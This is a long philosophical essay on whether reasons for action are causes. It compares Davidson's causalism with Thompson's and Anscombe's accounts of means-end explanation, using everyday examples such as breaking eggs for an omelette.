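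She answers that it depends on what the shopper would do in other circumstances. If someone asked why she was buying eggs, she would mention omelettes. If her partner phoned to say that he didn't want omelettes after all, she might put the eggs back. When someone has a motive to hide her reason, we can imagine circumstances in which she doesn't have that motive.

Sarah Paul objects that such conditionals may be evidence of a person's reason without being what makes it her reason. She also argues that we need causal processes to explain why these conditionals and not others are true of the shopper. Fritts replies that standard theories of conditionals don't require this. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, for example, "If her partner phoned, she would put the eggs back" is true if she puts them back in the nearest possible world in which he phones. Which world counts as nearest depends on the context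 in which we say the sentence.

I doubt this answers Paul. Stalnaker explains when the conditional is true, but Paul wanted to know which facts about the shopper make it true. An obvious candidate is a desire or plan that controls what the shopper does, which is the answer a causalist would give.

David Lewis thought that causation consists in facts about what would have happened otherwise. If he was right, Fritts faces another difficulty, because her conditionals might show that the shopper's reason is a cause after all. Fritts answers that causalists in the philosophy of action usually mean something stronger by a cause, something that produces its effect. This is a fair answer to those causalists, but a causalist who agreed with Lewis could accept her conditionals as a description of causation.

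### Causes in the background

Capraru separates three claims that Davidson defended together. Davidson held that our reasons cause our actions, that something is the agent's reason for an action because it causes that action, and that giving a reason is giving a causal explanation. Someone could accept that reasons cause actions and still reject the other two claims.

O'Brien (2018), in *Action explanation and its presuppositions*, takes a middle position of this kind. She argues that people who ask for and offer rationalizations merely presuppose that the agent's psychological states have a causal role, while the rational features of those states explain the action. If rationalizations were causal explanations, the causal features would have to explain something too, so O'Brien concludes that they aren't. This conclusion is compatible with intentions causing actions. When the man in the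 kitchen asks his sister why she is breaking eggs, he may assume that something in her mind is moving her hands, but he wants to know what she is up to.

Devin Curry, whom Fritts quotes, similarly says that people who ask why Patrick is walking to the fridge don't want to know what cognitive machinery produced his footsteps. But what someone wants to know doesn't determine what makes an answer correct. If I ask which restaurant made you ill, I may only want to know which place to avoid, but the name you give is the right answer only because the food there caused your illness. Davidson could likewise say that even if we have no interest in mental causes when we ask why Larry went to the barber, "for a haircut" might still be true because of what caused him to go.

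So O'Brien's position is attractive as an account of what we do when we ask for reasons, but it leaves Davidson's challenge mostly unanswered. The word "causal" can also be used quite broadly. Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, contends that many everyday psychological explanations are causal, though in a different sense from those of physical science. Someone who uses "causal" this broadly may agree with O'Brien about how these explanations work and disagree only about what to call them.

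### The coincidence argument

Although Capraru thinks that non-causalists have met Davidson's challenge, he sets them a new one. People often do what they have reason to do, and we can predict their actions from their reasons much better than chance. We would expect this if reasons tend to cause the actions they favour, but it would be an enormous coincidence if reasons had no influence on our actions.

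The argument also applies to means-end rationalizations. Someone can be making an omelette and fail for lack of eggs, but people who are making omelettes generally find some. Capraru asks why our actions fit together into larger ones so reliably if what we have reason to do never causes what we do.

A follower of Thompson might answer that the fit is partly a matter of how we describe people. We would soon stop saying that someone was making an omelette if nothing he did brought one closer. This would explain why the people we call omelette-makers tend to take suitable steps, but not why there are any omelette-makers, when human bodies could have moved in countless ways that serve no larger action.

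Wilson says it is a fundamental fact about agents that they won't try to do something unless they think it might promote one of their objectives. Capraru replies that this leaves out half of what needs explaining, which is that people would often have done something else if they had had strong enough reasons to do it. Capraru adds that our rationality doesn't look like a fundamental fact, because it comes and goes for ordinary reasons. Capraru imagines being short of sleep and eating a large pie meant for guests, then catching up on sleep and eating sensibly the next day.

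Non-causalists could instead say that a common cause produces both our reasons and our actions. Leibniz thought that God had arranged such a harmony between mind and body, and cognitive science might conceivably discover a less remote common cause, but nobody has found one. Or they could say that intentions cause actions and that we form our intentions "in the light of" our reasons. Capraru asks what "in the light of" means here if it doesn't mean that the reasons cause the intentions.

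The coincidence argument strongly supports the claim that our reasons, or our having them, help to cause what we do. It gives weaker support to Davidson's further claim that something is the reason for an action because it causes the action. Capraru argues that if something else made it the reason, it would be another coincidence that this other thing always accompanied causation. But a defender of irreducible purposes could say that acting for a purpose requires the agent's desires to guide her movements and also involves something more. Then it would be no coincidence that the two go together, and the climber would be a case of causation without the additional element. The argument also doesn't show that the sister's answer is itself a causal explanation, which Capraru also leaves open.

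### The unexplained "because"

Even if reasons are causes, we may still want to know what the sister's "because" means. Speaks complains that Thompson never tells us. If we had a catalogue of every person's actions and mental states, with all the causal relations between them, we could use it to work out which actions were intentional according to Davidson's early theory, leaving deviant chains aside. We couldn't do this with Thompson's theory, because we would also need to know which actions people were doing because they were doing others, in his special sense of "because".

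When I say that I am doing A because I am doing B, meaning that I am doing A for the sake of B, I am saying more than that I wouldn't be doing A unless I were doing B. A man who trips and breaks his nose wouldn't have broken it unless he had tripped, but he didn't break it in order to trip. A boy walking to school wouldn't be wearing out his shoes unless he were walking, but he isn't wearing them out in order to walk.

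One might also object that the conditional can be false when the rationalization is true. Fritts considers someone who buys eggs at a stand because she wants to see the farmer, whom she fancies. She is also making omelettes that evening, so she might go even if the farmer were away. The conditional would then be false, though seeing the farmer is her real reason. Fritts replies that the omelettes are not her reason for going, and that more than the farmer's absence would have to change for them to become one, so if the farmer were away and nothing else were different, she would stay at home.

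Capraru answers with a case that needs no further change. Every Thursday a supermarket sells avocados at a discount, and someone goes there to buy them. He is also running out of yogurt but never thinks of it. If he had heard that the discount was cancelled, he would have consulted his usual checklist, noticed the yogurt and gone anyway. So he would have gone even if he hadn't been buying cheap avocados, although he went because he was buying them.

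More detailed conditionals might do better. He will probably head for the avocados and walk past the yogurt, which he wouldn't do if he had come for yogurt. But we chose this conditional because we already knew what shopping for avocados looks like. Probably no one could list the right conditionals for every action without using the idea of doing one thing for the sake of another.

Thompson's defenders can reply that this idea is primitive, meaning that we can't define it in simpler terms. Huoranszki, who thinks Thompson's theory might be read as teleological, gives an argument that would support them. Causalists try to explain an action's purpose by a desire that the agent means to satisfy. But to do something in order to satisfy a desire, the agent must already understand the action as a means to an end. Huoranszki infers that purposes come first and that we can't derive them from desires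 and their effects.

This may not persuade a causalist, because Davidson's primary reason already includes a belief about means. Davidson can agree that the agent needs to understand how the action would bring about the end, and add that this understanding is one of the causes of her action. A fairer objection is that Davidson leaves something unanalysed too. He says that a reason must cause an action in the right way, but doubts that anyone can say what the right way is. Even so, he explains more than Thompson does before he reaches this point, and people who take the "because" as primitive still need an answer to the coincidence argument.

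We can know how to apply a notion even if it is primitive. To find out whether his sister is breaking eggs because she is making an omelette, the man in the kitchen can tell her that nobody wants one and see whether she stops. On the primitivist view, her stopping is good evidence of her purpose, but having that purpose doesn't consist in being disposed to stop.

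## Why both terms of the explanation must be actions

In "I'm breaking eggs because I'm making an omelette", there is an action on each side of "because". Thompson thinks the most basic explanations of action all have this form, in which one action explains another. Hurley (2009), in a review of Thompson's book *Life and Action*, describes the view Thompson opposes, which is that desires are states of mind and that they explain our actions at the most basic level. Thompson rejects both claims. He agrees that people often explain what they do by what they want or intend, but he thinks wanting and intending are less like states than like actions under way.

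Plenty of reasons are neither actions nor desires. A blog post on the theory, *Thompson's "Naïve Action Theory"* (2011), gives the example "I am going to the hospital because my throat hurts." A sore throat isn't an action, but someone who goes to hospital because of one is normally also getting it treated. If he weren't doing something like that, we would wonder what his throat had to do with the trip. Vogler defends a general version of this answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that whenever (or almost whenever) people have some other sort of reason for doing something, they also have the reason that it is a step in, or part of, a larger action of theirs.

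A causalist can say much the same about desires, though. The patient presumably wants his throat treated, and the sister wants to make an omelette. If an action and a desire can both explain what someone is doing, we need a way to tell which explanation depends on the other.

### Doing, trying, intending and wanting

Thompson compares four kinds of statement: "I am doing A", "I am trying to do A", "I intend to do A" and "I want to do A". As Speaks explains, any of them can stand on either side of "because", which gives sixteen forms of explanation. "I'm trying to find a whisk because I'm making an omelette" explains an attempt by citing an action. "I want to borrow a whisk because I intend to make an omelette" mentions no action under way, yet it seems to give a reason in the same sense. Causalists have mostly discussed two of the sixteen forms, in which a want or an intention explains an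 action.

Thompson also claims that each of the four statements entails the ones after it but none of the ones before it. If the sister is making an omelette, she is trying to make one, and she intends and wants to. But she could want to make an omelette without intending to, or intend to make one tomorrow without yet trying. We have to restrict the claim to intentional actions, since the man whose saw squeaks without his knowledge is making it squeak but isn't trying to.

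One objection is that trying doesn't entail intending. Suppose a man tries to open a jar that he is almost sure is stuck. If intending to do something implies believing that one will do it, he is trying to open the jar without intending to. Thompson replies that "intend" is ambiguous and that in one good sense it doesn't imply this belief. Speaks suggests that "decided to" might express that sense, and the man does seem to have decided to open the jar.

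People also seem to intend things they don't want to do, such as going to the dentist. Thompson replies similarly that "want" is also ambiguous. Someone can say without contradiction that he doesn't want to do what he wants to do, because he wants to do what he ought to do. In one sense, the patient in the waiting room would rather be anywhere else, but in another he wants to see the dentist, which is why he is there.

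Hurley doubts that this deals with weakness of will. Someone who has resolved to stop smoking may feel an urge for a cigarette and give in. She intends to smoke, but Hurley questions whether she wants to, even in Thompson's preferred sense. It seems natural to say that she does, since she is after a cigarette even if she disapproves of smoking it. But then "she wants to smoke" means little more than that smoking is what she is up to. Thompson may be happy with this result, but causalists should be less so, because they need wanting to be something definite enough to cause her to reach for the packet.

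Thompson's view that intentional actions have smaller intentional actions as parts raises another difficulty. Kawase reports his example of someone who pushes a stone from one place to another. She also pushes it along the first half of the way, and the first half of that, and eventually along stretches too short for her to think about. Thompson says she does all this intentionally. If his entailments hold, she must also intend to push the stone along each tiny stretch, which is hard to believe if an intention is a state of mind. So the entailments are plausible here only if we already accept Thompson's account of intending.

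### The argument from failure

If the man who went for a knife without knowing that he had no jelly is also snowed in and can't get any, he isn't really making a sandwich. "He's getting a knife because he's making a sandwich" is then false, since "because" requires both clauses to be true. But he is still getting the knife intentionally and for a reason, and the obvious candidate is that he wants to make a sandwich.

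Another man does have jelly. The two men walk to the drawer in the same way, and everything seems the same to them. It would be strange if, because of what was in the cupboard, they had completely different kinds of reason for getting a knife. The causalist concludes that even the man with jelly is getting a knife because he wants to make a sandwich, and that "because I'm making a sandwich" is not his real reason.

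Thompson states the argument in a passage that the blog post *Life and Action, again* (2009) quotes at length. His version includes the premise that people must have some grasp of their own reasons, even if they couldn't put them into words. A man might think he is filling a household's water supply when he isn't, perhaps because a pipe has burst. If he can't tell his situation from one in which the water is getting through, whatever he grasps as his reason must be present in both, and his wanting to fill the supply seems to be the only thing that is.

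The reasoning resembles the argument from illusion, an old argument in the philosophy of perception. Someone who hallucinates a tomato isn't aware of any material object. Someone who sees a real tomato may have an experience just like the hallucination, so some philosophers have inferred that she too is directly aware only of something in her mind. Most philosophers now think this argument is flawed, though they disagree about what the flaw is.

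Thompson replies that the argument from failure proves too much. Suppose that there is jelly but all the knives are dirty, so the man doesn't get a knife. Then it is false that he is getting a knife for any reason, and only his trying to get one needs explaining. If a man's reasons can't depend on how things turn out, then even with a drawer full of clean knives he has a reason only for trying to get one. The same would go for everything anyone does, so nobody would ever have a reason for doing something, only for trying to do it. Thompson infers that there would be no intentional actions.

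Speaks asks whether this conclusion is really absurd. Someone could accept it and add that trying is a kind of action, done intentionally and for reasons. But few causalists would want to take this view. Davidson was explaining why Larry went to the barber, and would hardly have been satisfied with explaining only why Larry tried to go.

The causalist has a better answer, because the jelly and knife arguments differ. In the jelly case the causalist says that two similar men have the same reason, while in the knife case Thompson has him say that the same thing needs explaining for both men. But one cause can have different results in different circumstances, just as the same kick may score a goal on a calm day and miss on a windy one. So wanting a sandwich might explain why one man gets a knife and why another, whose knives are all dirty, only tries to. Thompson's reply rules out the principle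 that success makes no difference to any question about reasons, but a causalist can defend the argument from failure without that principle.

A more direct reply denies that the two men must have the same reason. People say they are taking an umbrella because it is raining. If the rain has stopped without their noticing, we say they are taking it because they think it is raining, but we don't usually conclude that nobody has ever taken an umbrella because of the rain. A parallel reply about perception, described in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, denies that seeing consists of an inner experience, which illusions share, plus a link to the outside world. Thompson can similarly say that the man with jelly is getting a knife because he is making a sandwich, while the man without it is getting one because he wants to make a sandwich. He accepts that when an action fails in this way, a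 psychological rationalization must replace the means-end one.

But the two men still seem too alike for an action to explain what one does and a state of mind to explain what the other does. Speaks points out that the argument about the dirty knives does nothing to remove this worry. Thompson's real answer is that wanting to make a sandwich and making one are not very different.

### Wanting as an early stage of doing

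Philosophers call believing, supposing and guessing *propositional attitudes* because they are attitudes towards claims that can be true or false, such as the claim that there is jelly in the cupboard. Many philosophers treat wanting and intending the same way, but Speaks notes that the grammar is different. We say "I want to make a sandwich" but not "I believe to make a sandwich", and "to make a sandwich" seems to name an action rather than a claim. We also say "I want an omelette", where "an omelette" names neither an action nor a claim. Kawase explains that Thompson regards such sentences as incomplete ways of expressing a want whose proper object is an action.

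A defender of the usual view can try to rephrase "intend to" as "intend that". Thompson argues that this can't be done for someone who intends to walk to school. "I intend that I walk to school" sounds like an intention to make a habit of it. "I intend that I am walking to school" sounds as if it doesn't matter whether I arrive. "I intend that I walked to school" puts the walk in the past. He concludes that someone who intends to walk to school doesn't intend any claim to be true.

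This argument relies too heavily on a quirk of English. "The doctor insists that I walk to school today" is about a single walk, because "walk" after a verb like "insist" is a subjunctive, which in the first person looks the same as the habitual present. Speaks's own example of a desire with a "that" clause, the desire that Notre Dame win another national title, is also about one victory and not a habit of winning. So "I intend that I walk to school" is clumsy, but it can be about a single walk. Kawase worries more generally that Thompson's method gives us no way of knowing in advance which grammatical differences matter. For example, the "s" in "she walks" surely doesn't mark a difference in the nature of walking.

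The grammatical difference may still reflect a real one. If I intend that I leave a party by ten, I could bring that about by asking a friend to drag me out, whereas intending to leave seems to be intending to do something myself. But even if we always want and intend to do things, wanting and intending could still be states of mind. Being afraid to fly, for example, is a state of mind about doing something, not an early stage of a flight.

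The way people express their intentions gives Thompson some further support. *What is the content of an intention in action?* (*Ratio*, 2010) proposes that the proper way to express an intention while acting is to state what one is doing, as in "I am doing such-and-such". Davidson thought that expressing an intention took a verdict that the action was desirable. The proposal fits how people talk, since the sister says "I'm making an omelette" and not "Making an omelette is best." But this doesn't show that the intention is itself an action, because someone who says "It's raining" expresses a belief that is distinct from the rain.

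Thompson proposes that "Martha wanted to cross the street", "Martha intended to cross the street" and "Martha was crossing the street" all present the same action as unfinished, or in his words "coiled up", while "Martha crossed the street" presents it as finished, or "unfurled". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that to intend to do something is to be in progress towards doing it, though the progress may be so slight or so interrupted that it would be odd to say one was doing it. Devlin Russell defends a similar theory in *Intention as action under development* (2020), where he compares an intention to a tadpole, which is already a frog at an early stage of development.

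If this is right, the man without jelly is less puzzling, because he and the man with jelly are both at some stage of making a sandwich. It would also explain why wants and intentions can explain an action, as unfinished actions can, and why finished actions can't. And it would connect Anscombe's uses of "intention", since intending to go upstairs and going upstairs intentionally would both be ways of having that action in progress.

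The comparison with tadpoles conflicts with Thompson's entailments, however. A frog is no longer a tadpole, but according to Thompson someone who is crossing the street still intends and wants to cross it. So "she wants to cross" would have to mean that she has reached at least the first stage, rather than only the first, just as a runner who has completed ten miles has also completed five.

The proposal is most convincing for intentions that someone has begun to carry out, and less so for a man of thirty who intends to learn Italian when he retires. The example of the napping organizer doesn't help Thompson here, because the organizer has already organized some peasants, while this man has never had or arranged an Italian lesson. He does have a settled frame of mind, which might lead him to keep a grammar book he would otherwise throw away. Wants are even harder for the proposal to explain,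 because people often want both to leave a job and to stay in it, and they can hardly be making progress towards both.

### A society without "want"

Thompson's main argument that means-end rationalizations come first uses an imaginary society, a strategy the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Wilfrid Sellars. The people in this society explain actions only by other actions. They can say "I did A" and "I'm doing A", and like us they use the "-ing" form for falling leaves and moving planets as well as for what people do on purpose. But they have no words for wanting, intending or trying.

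They can say more than one might expect, because like us they also use the "-ing" form for things planned for later and for projects someone has paused. But these uses can confuse people. A cook who is making a salad but hasn't got to the persimmons yet could truthfully say both that she is slicing persimmons because she is making a salad and that she isn't slicing persimmons.

To avoid this, they introduce "going to". The cook can then say that she is going to slice the persimmons because she is making a salad. According to Speaks, they next find it useful to distinguish people they think will finish what they are going to do from people they think won't. If a man is packing for a train that has been cancelled, "He's going to catch the train" is misleading, so they start to say that he intends to catch it, or wants to. In the encyclopedia's slightly different account of this last step, "intend"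 indicates that an action has got no further than planning, and "want" allows that even the planning may not have started. In both versions, people use the new words to say how an action is progressing. Philosophers who later take these words to name inner causes have misunderstood what they are for.

Thompson compares this with the history of money. Two people can barter in a society that has never heard of money or credit, but money and credit presuppose a way of life in which people could barter. It would be absurd to insist that someone who swaps a fish for a loaf is really buying, selling, granting a loan and cancelling it all at the same time. He thinks it is equally absurd to insist that "I'm making an omelette" is really a report of a desire.

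The story shows that words like "want" could have come into use as a way of keeping track of actions, but not that they fail to name states of mind. A desert tribe might introduce "thirsty" to predict who will reach for the water next, and the word would still name a bodily state that makes people reach for water. The people in the story may also have desires even though they can't talk about them. By Thompson's own entailments, they want to do everything they do intentionally. This weakens the comparison with barter, because swapping a fish for a loaf doesn't already involve credit, while making an omelette intentionally does already involve wanting to make it. Thompson can answer that their wanting is just the action's being under way, but this answer relies on the account of wanting from the previous step of his argument. Bianchin says that the story is plausible if the argument from aspect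 succeeds, and it is hard to see how the story could persuade anyone who rejected that argument.

Speaks asks whether we could equally imagine a society that used only psychological rationalizations. Its members would say "I'm breaking eggs because I want to make an omelette" but never "because I'm making an omelette". This seems possible. Thompson could reply that they would still need to understand what making an omelette is in order to say what they wanted, while the people in his society can talk about making omelettes without a word for wanting. This asymmetry is real, but it concerns words for actions, not explanations by actions. People who could say what they wanted to do, and which steps were parts of which actions, would lack only one use of "because".

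The people in Thompson's society also have to tell actions from other processes, since like us they use the same form of words for the cook's chopping and a falling tree's leaning. Bianchin adds the example of a missile that is turning left because it is going to hit its target. He argues that the cook is special because she represents her goal, and that any theory of intentional action has to include this representation. He also thinks that the psychological explanation is just as naive as explanation by a larger action. An author halfway through a paper thinks of the whole paper as she writes each sentence, including what she has done and what is still to do, and she needs no theory to notice this. Thompson's people could try asking the cook "Why?", as Anscombe would, since a tree can't answer. But what the cook can say about her chopping seems to depend on what she knows, and so far they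 have no words for knowledge either.

### What the agent has to believe

Kieran Setiya proposes a related principle, which he calls Belief: anyone who acts intentionally must be intentionally doing at least one thing that he believes he is doing. The man without jelly satisfies it because he is walking across the kitchen and believes that he is, even though he is wrong about the sandwich. A second principle is that people who act for a reason must believe of some particular reason that they are acting on it, though they may be wrong about which. Setiya holds that a good theory of action must explain why these connections between action and belief are necessary, and that only a theory in which states of mind cause our actions can do so.

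Speaks thinks Thompson's theory is open to this objection. If acting intentionally is a matter of how one action fits into another, it is unclear why the agent must believe anything. The objection also applies to some causalists, since Setiya first used it against the theory that a belief and a desire are enough to make an action intentional. Nothing in that theory guarantees that someone whose belief and desire cause him to act will also believe that he is acting.

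Speaks suggests that Thompson might explain belief by intentional action, rather than the reverse. Thompson might also say that the special "because" already requires awareness. Anscombe's question "Why?" requires it too, since the question doesn't apply to the man who didn't know that his saw was squeaking. Thompson grants, at least for the sake of argument, that people must have some grasp of why they are doing what they are doing. But if he builds this into the "because", he has stated the connection with belief without explaining it. He also can't treat belief as he treats wanting, because belief is a state by his own grammatical test. So even if he is right about wants and intentions, acting for a reason involves something psychological that isn't an action at an early stage. That is a problem for anyone who hoped to do without states of mind altogether, though one action could still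 explain another.

Setiya's principles can be doubted. Metapsychology's review of *Reasons without Rationalism*, the book in which he defends Belief, denies that Belief is obviously true. Butterfill (2001) argues in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* that people do some purposive actions because they are aware of reasons for them, and others without being aware of such reasons. A driver deep in conversation may signal because he is turning left, and be surprised a moment later to hear that he did either. He probably believed throughout that he was driving home, which is enough for Belief. But it is much less clear that he had any belief about why he was signalling, unless we credit him with one that never crossed his mind.

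## How chains of reasons continue and where they stop

After the sister says she is making an omelette, her brother can ask why. She is making breakfast for their father. She is making him breakfast because she is getting him out of the house by nine, and he won't leave on an empty stomach. She is getting him out because she is preparing a surprise party for him. Four explanations link the five actions in this chain, from breaking eggs to preparing the party.

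We can call a means-end rationalization *non-final* when the agent is doing the explaining action for the sake of something further, so it makes sense to ask "Why?" again. Here, "I'm breaking eggs because I'm making an omelette" and the next two explanations are non-final. The last is final, assuming she isn't preparing the party for the sake of anything else she is doing.

### What one answer explains

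"Because I'm making an omelette" shows the brother why she is breaking the eggs into a bowl rather than boiling them, and why she will stop after three. He doesn't need to know about the party to understand this, and her answer would be just as true if she were practising for a cookery exam. But it doesn't explain why she is making an omelette, or why she keeps looking at the clock.

Time matters because a further end can change what counts as doing the nearer thing well. Small (2018), in *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge*, describes someone walking to his department for a meeting. Considered just as walking, it is going fine, since he isn't stumbling or heading the wrong way. But at this pace he will miss the meeting, so he ought to start running. Similarly, if the father spends too long in the shower, the sister may scramble the eggs instead. Her brother will find this odd if he knows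 only that she was making an omelette.

"She is breaking eggs because she is preparing a surprise party" sounds strange at first, as if the eggs were for a cake, but it seems true once we know the steps in between. If it is, the relation may be *transitive*, meaning that whenever someone does A for the sake of B, and B for the sake of C, she also does A for the sake of C. Anscombe includes something like this in the A–D order in *Intention*, since the man at the pump moves his arm in order to poison the household.

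There are apparent counterexamples, though. Suppose the sister is also chopping chives because she is making an omelette. She is making the omelette to get her father out of the house by nine, but the chopping takes five minutes and makes him less likely to leave on time. She surely isn't chopping chives in order to get him out.

A defender of transitivity can answer that we described her actions too loosely. Any omelette would get her father out of the house. She is chopping the chives to make a *good* omelette, and she is making a good omelette to please him. So there are two chains, and neither includes chopping chives to get him out. This seems right, and it fits the general point that we explain actions under descriptions. But it means we can't safely join any two true answers. We also have to check that what A contributes to B is something B needs in order to serve C. It usually is,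 which is why the inference seems natural.

### Dropping an aim and picking one up

Suppose a friend phones while the sister is still breaking eggs and says that most of the guests are ill. The sister calls off the party but goes on with breakfast, because her father is hungry anyway. She is still breaking eggs because she is making an omelette, but no longer because she is preparing a party, so the nearer explanation still holds although the further one does not.

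If she had wanted her father fed only so that he would leave, she would probably have put the eggs back in the fridge once she abandoned that aim. So what someone does after abandoning a further end is evidence of whether she had other reasons for the nearer one.

People can also acquire an aim partway through an action. In *Basic Activity*, Hornsby imagines a runner called Clare who sets out with no particular distance in mind. After a quarter of a mile, she notices that the track has distances marked on it and decides to run a mile. Hornsby thinks that Clare runs a mile intentionally, but that this aim doesn't explain why she ran the first stretch, since she hadn't yet thought of running a mile. A single run can therefore have different explanations at the start and the end, so someone who asks "Why?" needs to specify which part of the run they mean.

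### Vogler on finishing

Vogler's account of where chains end starts from instrumentalism, the view that all reasons for action are means-end reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she notices that most philosophers take this view for granted even though others have refuted it many times. She infers that it contains an insight, which its defenders express badly by treating it as a claim about desires and how the mind works. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, had argued that logic is about relations between propositions, not how people think. Vogler similarly studies reasons for action through the structure of actions.

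She calls a reason for taking a step *calculative* if it counts as a reason because the step leads towards finishing the action or is part of the larger whole. The sister has a calculative reason to break eggs, another to make breakfast, and so on up to preparing the party. She has finished when the balloons are up and the guests are hiding, and if the party isn't a step in anything larger, there are no more calculative reasons to give.

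It doesn't follow that the party is a good idea. Vogler accepts that people have other kinds of reasons, but she thinks these depend on calculative reasons and not the other way round. The sister's affection for her father may affect how she organizes the party, but only because there are steps for it to affect. On Vogler's view, someone who organizes a murder flawlessly need not be irrational, which is why she called her book *Reasonably Vicious*. She says that theories requiring every action to reflect a large-scale conception of the good resemble a kind of paranoia.

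The point where an action stops isn't always the agent's goal, though Vogler is surely right that a person can't carry out a complicated project without steps. Another of Hornsby's runners, Dawn, decides to run until she is out of breath because she thinks it will be good for her health. She finishes when she is out of breath, but being out of breath isn't her goal. Some activities have no finishing point of their own. Someone may play the piano for a while and stop only because she ought to be doing something else.

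Vogler could reply that Dawn's run is part of a larger action, such as keeping fit. Perhaps it is, but keeping fit has no finishing point either, and Dawn isn't running to get it over with. Calling her run part of keeping fit identifies the larger action it belongs to, but doesn't explain what she finds worthwhile about keeping fit.

### Anscombe on the point of it all

Anscombe holds that a chain of reasons needs to end in what she calls a *desirability characterization*, an answer that presents the thing wanted as good or attractive in some respect, for instance as pleasant or healthy. Until someone gives such an answer, we can keep asking what the thing he wants is for, or what is desirable about it. After that, it no longer makes sense to ask "What for?" in the same series. If Dawn says that running is healthy, we can ask whether it really is, or whether she has time for it, but it would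 be odd to ask what being healthy is for.

A desirability characterization doesn't have to be respectable. Anscombe's example is "It befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews." The speaker has answered "What for?" by showing what he sees in the proposed act, but she says we can still attack his reasoning even if it contains no fallacy. There is also no one good that everyone must pursue. She quotes the Latin tag *bonum est multiplex* ("the good takes many forms") and denies that recognizing one of these forms forces anybody to want it.

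She also criticizes Aristotle's argument that all of a person's actions aim at a single final end. Even if each chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, they need not all stop at the same place, just as train passengers all get off somewhere but not necessarily at the same station.

In the pump example, the last few answers are of different sorts. The man is poisoning the household and thereby bringing down a government, and he hopes that a much better society will follow. Millgram explains that the action stops at bringing down the government, because the man has no real idea how the better society would come about. He would need a working sense of how one thing leads to another, though not a sophisticated theory, for the better society to be something he is bringing about and not just hoping for. It can still be the point of the action, because it shows what he finds good about bringing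 the government down.

A chain of means-end rationalizations can end for at least two reasons. The agent may not be doing anything larger, or he may hope for something larger without knowing how his action would achieve it. Anscombe thinks we can still ask what the point is in both cases, and her answer isn't a further action.

Not all of her followers have agreed that an action needs such a point. Frey (2023) lists Thompson, Setiya and David Velleman among the philosophers who think that acting intentionally requires knowing what one is doing but not seeing it as good. Davidson accepted the requirement about goodness and rejected the one about knowledge.

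Suppose a man carries his kitchen chairs into the garden one at a time and turns them all upside down. When we ask what is good about this, he says "Nothing", apparently seriously. We wouldn't understand him, but we would hardly doubt that he was moving the chairs intentionally, or that he was carrying each one out because he was turning them all upside down in the garden. A defender of Anscombe might insist that he must get some satisfaction from it. But if we say this whatever he tells us, the requirement that he see some good in his action no longer excludes anything. That requirement seems more plausible as a condition on our understanding why someone is doing something than on his doing it intentionally.

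### Answers that name no further end

Many ordinary answers to "Why?" don't mention anything the agent is trying to achieve. Singh's *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* sets out the three kinds of motive that Anscombe distinguishes. Forward-looking motives name an end. Backward-looking motives, such as revenge, gratitude, remorse and pity, concern a past event or the present situation. Someone who gives what she calls a motive-in-general, such as friendship or love of truth, is inviting us to see the action in a certain light.

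An avenger can explain a killing in two ways. If he says "I killed him because he killed my father", he cites someone else's completed action, which at first seems a clear exception to the claim that reasons belong to larger actions. But he could also say "I killed him because I was avenging my father". This is a means-end rationalization, since the killing is how he carries out his revenge. Vogler might well take this as support for her view that the calculative reason is always present as well.

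But the two answers aren't independent. To avenge someone is to harm another person because of what he did to them, so we can't understand the larger action unless we already understand how a past wrong can be a reason for harming somebody. Going to hospital because of a sore throat is different, since we can understand what it is to get a throat treated without first understanding why anyone would go to hospital. The backward-looking answer is a different kind of rationalization, and the means-end answer depends on it for its meaning. Similarly, if I thank my neighbour by bringing her a cake, part of what makes this thanking is that I am doing it because she looked after my cat.

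Keeping a promise can come in the middle of a chain of reasons or at its end. Anscombe's petition signer is keeping a promise by joining a campaign, and Millgram quotes a further line in which she is also avoiding trouble with the conspirators who extracted the promise. If she is keeping the promise to avoid that trouble, "I'm keeping a promise" is not the final answer to why she is signing. Someone more scrupulous might sign only because she had promised, and then keeping the promise would be the last action in the chain. She would still be signing because she was keeping a promise, but we would have to mention the promise itself to explain why she was keeping it.

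Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, doubts that chains of this kind are means-end chains. If I knock on your door and wait for an answer because I am respecting your privacy, Sylvan says that knocking is what respecting your privacy consists in at that moment, and that I don't see this respect as a result my knocking will help to produce. Someone who did see it that way might read one person's diary to stop someone else from reading ten.

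Part of this disagreement is about the word "means". Vogler, whom Sylvan quotes, deliberately counts part-whole relations as calculative, while Sylvan uses "means" only for what helps to bring something about. In Vogler's wider sense, "I'm knocking because I'm respecting your privacy" is a means-end rationalization, much like "I'm raising my arm because I'm voting." But Sylvan is right that people don't always treat the last action in a chain as a result to be promoted. They may do it for the sake of something they value, and we can't learn whether they do from a list of their actions.

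"For fun" doesn't name a larger action. "I'm skiing because I'm having fun" most naturally means that the speaker keeps skiing because she is enjoying it, not that skiing is a step towards having had fun. In Anscombe's terms, "for fun" is a desirability characterization. It completes a chain of reasons by giving its point, as in "I am waxing my skis because I am going skiing, and I am going skiing for fun."

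If someone answers the question "Why?" with "No particular reason", they give no reason, so there is no rationalization. Singh points out that Anscombe counts idle actions as intentional, so for her acting intentionally isn't the same as acting for a reason. The question can also still apply when the answer is "I don't know why I did it". But even an idle action usually contains smaller actions that the person does for a reason. A man drawing a spiral on an envelope for no particular reason may be turning the envelope because he is drawing a spiral.

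### Is there always something smaller?

The sister's chain also continues in this direction. She breaks an egg by picking it up, tapping it on the rim of the bowl and pulling the shell apart. If her brother asked why she was tapping it, she could say that she was breaking it. Thompson conjectures that something like this is always true. Whenever somebody has done something intentionally, there is something else that she did because she was doing it. Speaks puts the conjecture in the present tense:

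If S is doing A intentionally, then there is some B such that S is doing B because S is doing A.

Suppose the sister is breaking an egg intentionally. According to the conjecture, she is doing something because she is breaking it, such as tapping it on the bowl. The "because" gives her reason for tapping it, and if she is tapping it for a reason, she is tapping it intentionally. The conjecture then applies to the tapping, so she must be doing something because she is tapping the egg. She is doing that intentionally too, and so on without end.

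An endless series doesn't have to contain infinitely many actions, since it could go round in a circle. To rule this out, we need to assume that "in order to" is transitive and that nobody does a thing in order to do that very thing. If the series ever led back to breaking the egg, then by transitivity she would be breaking the egg in order to break the egg. With these two assumptions, anyone who does one thing intentionally does infinitely many things intentionally.

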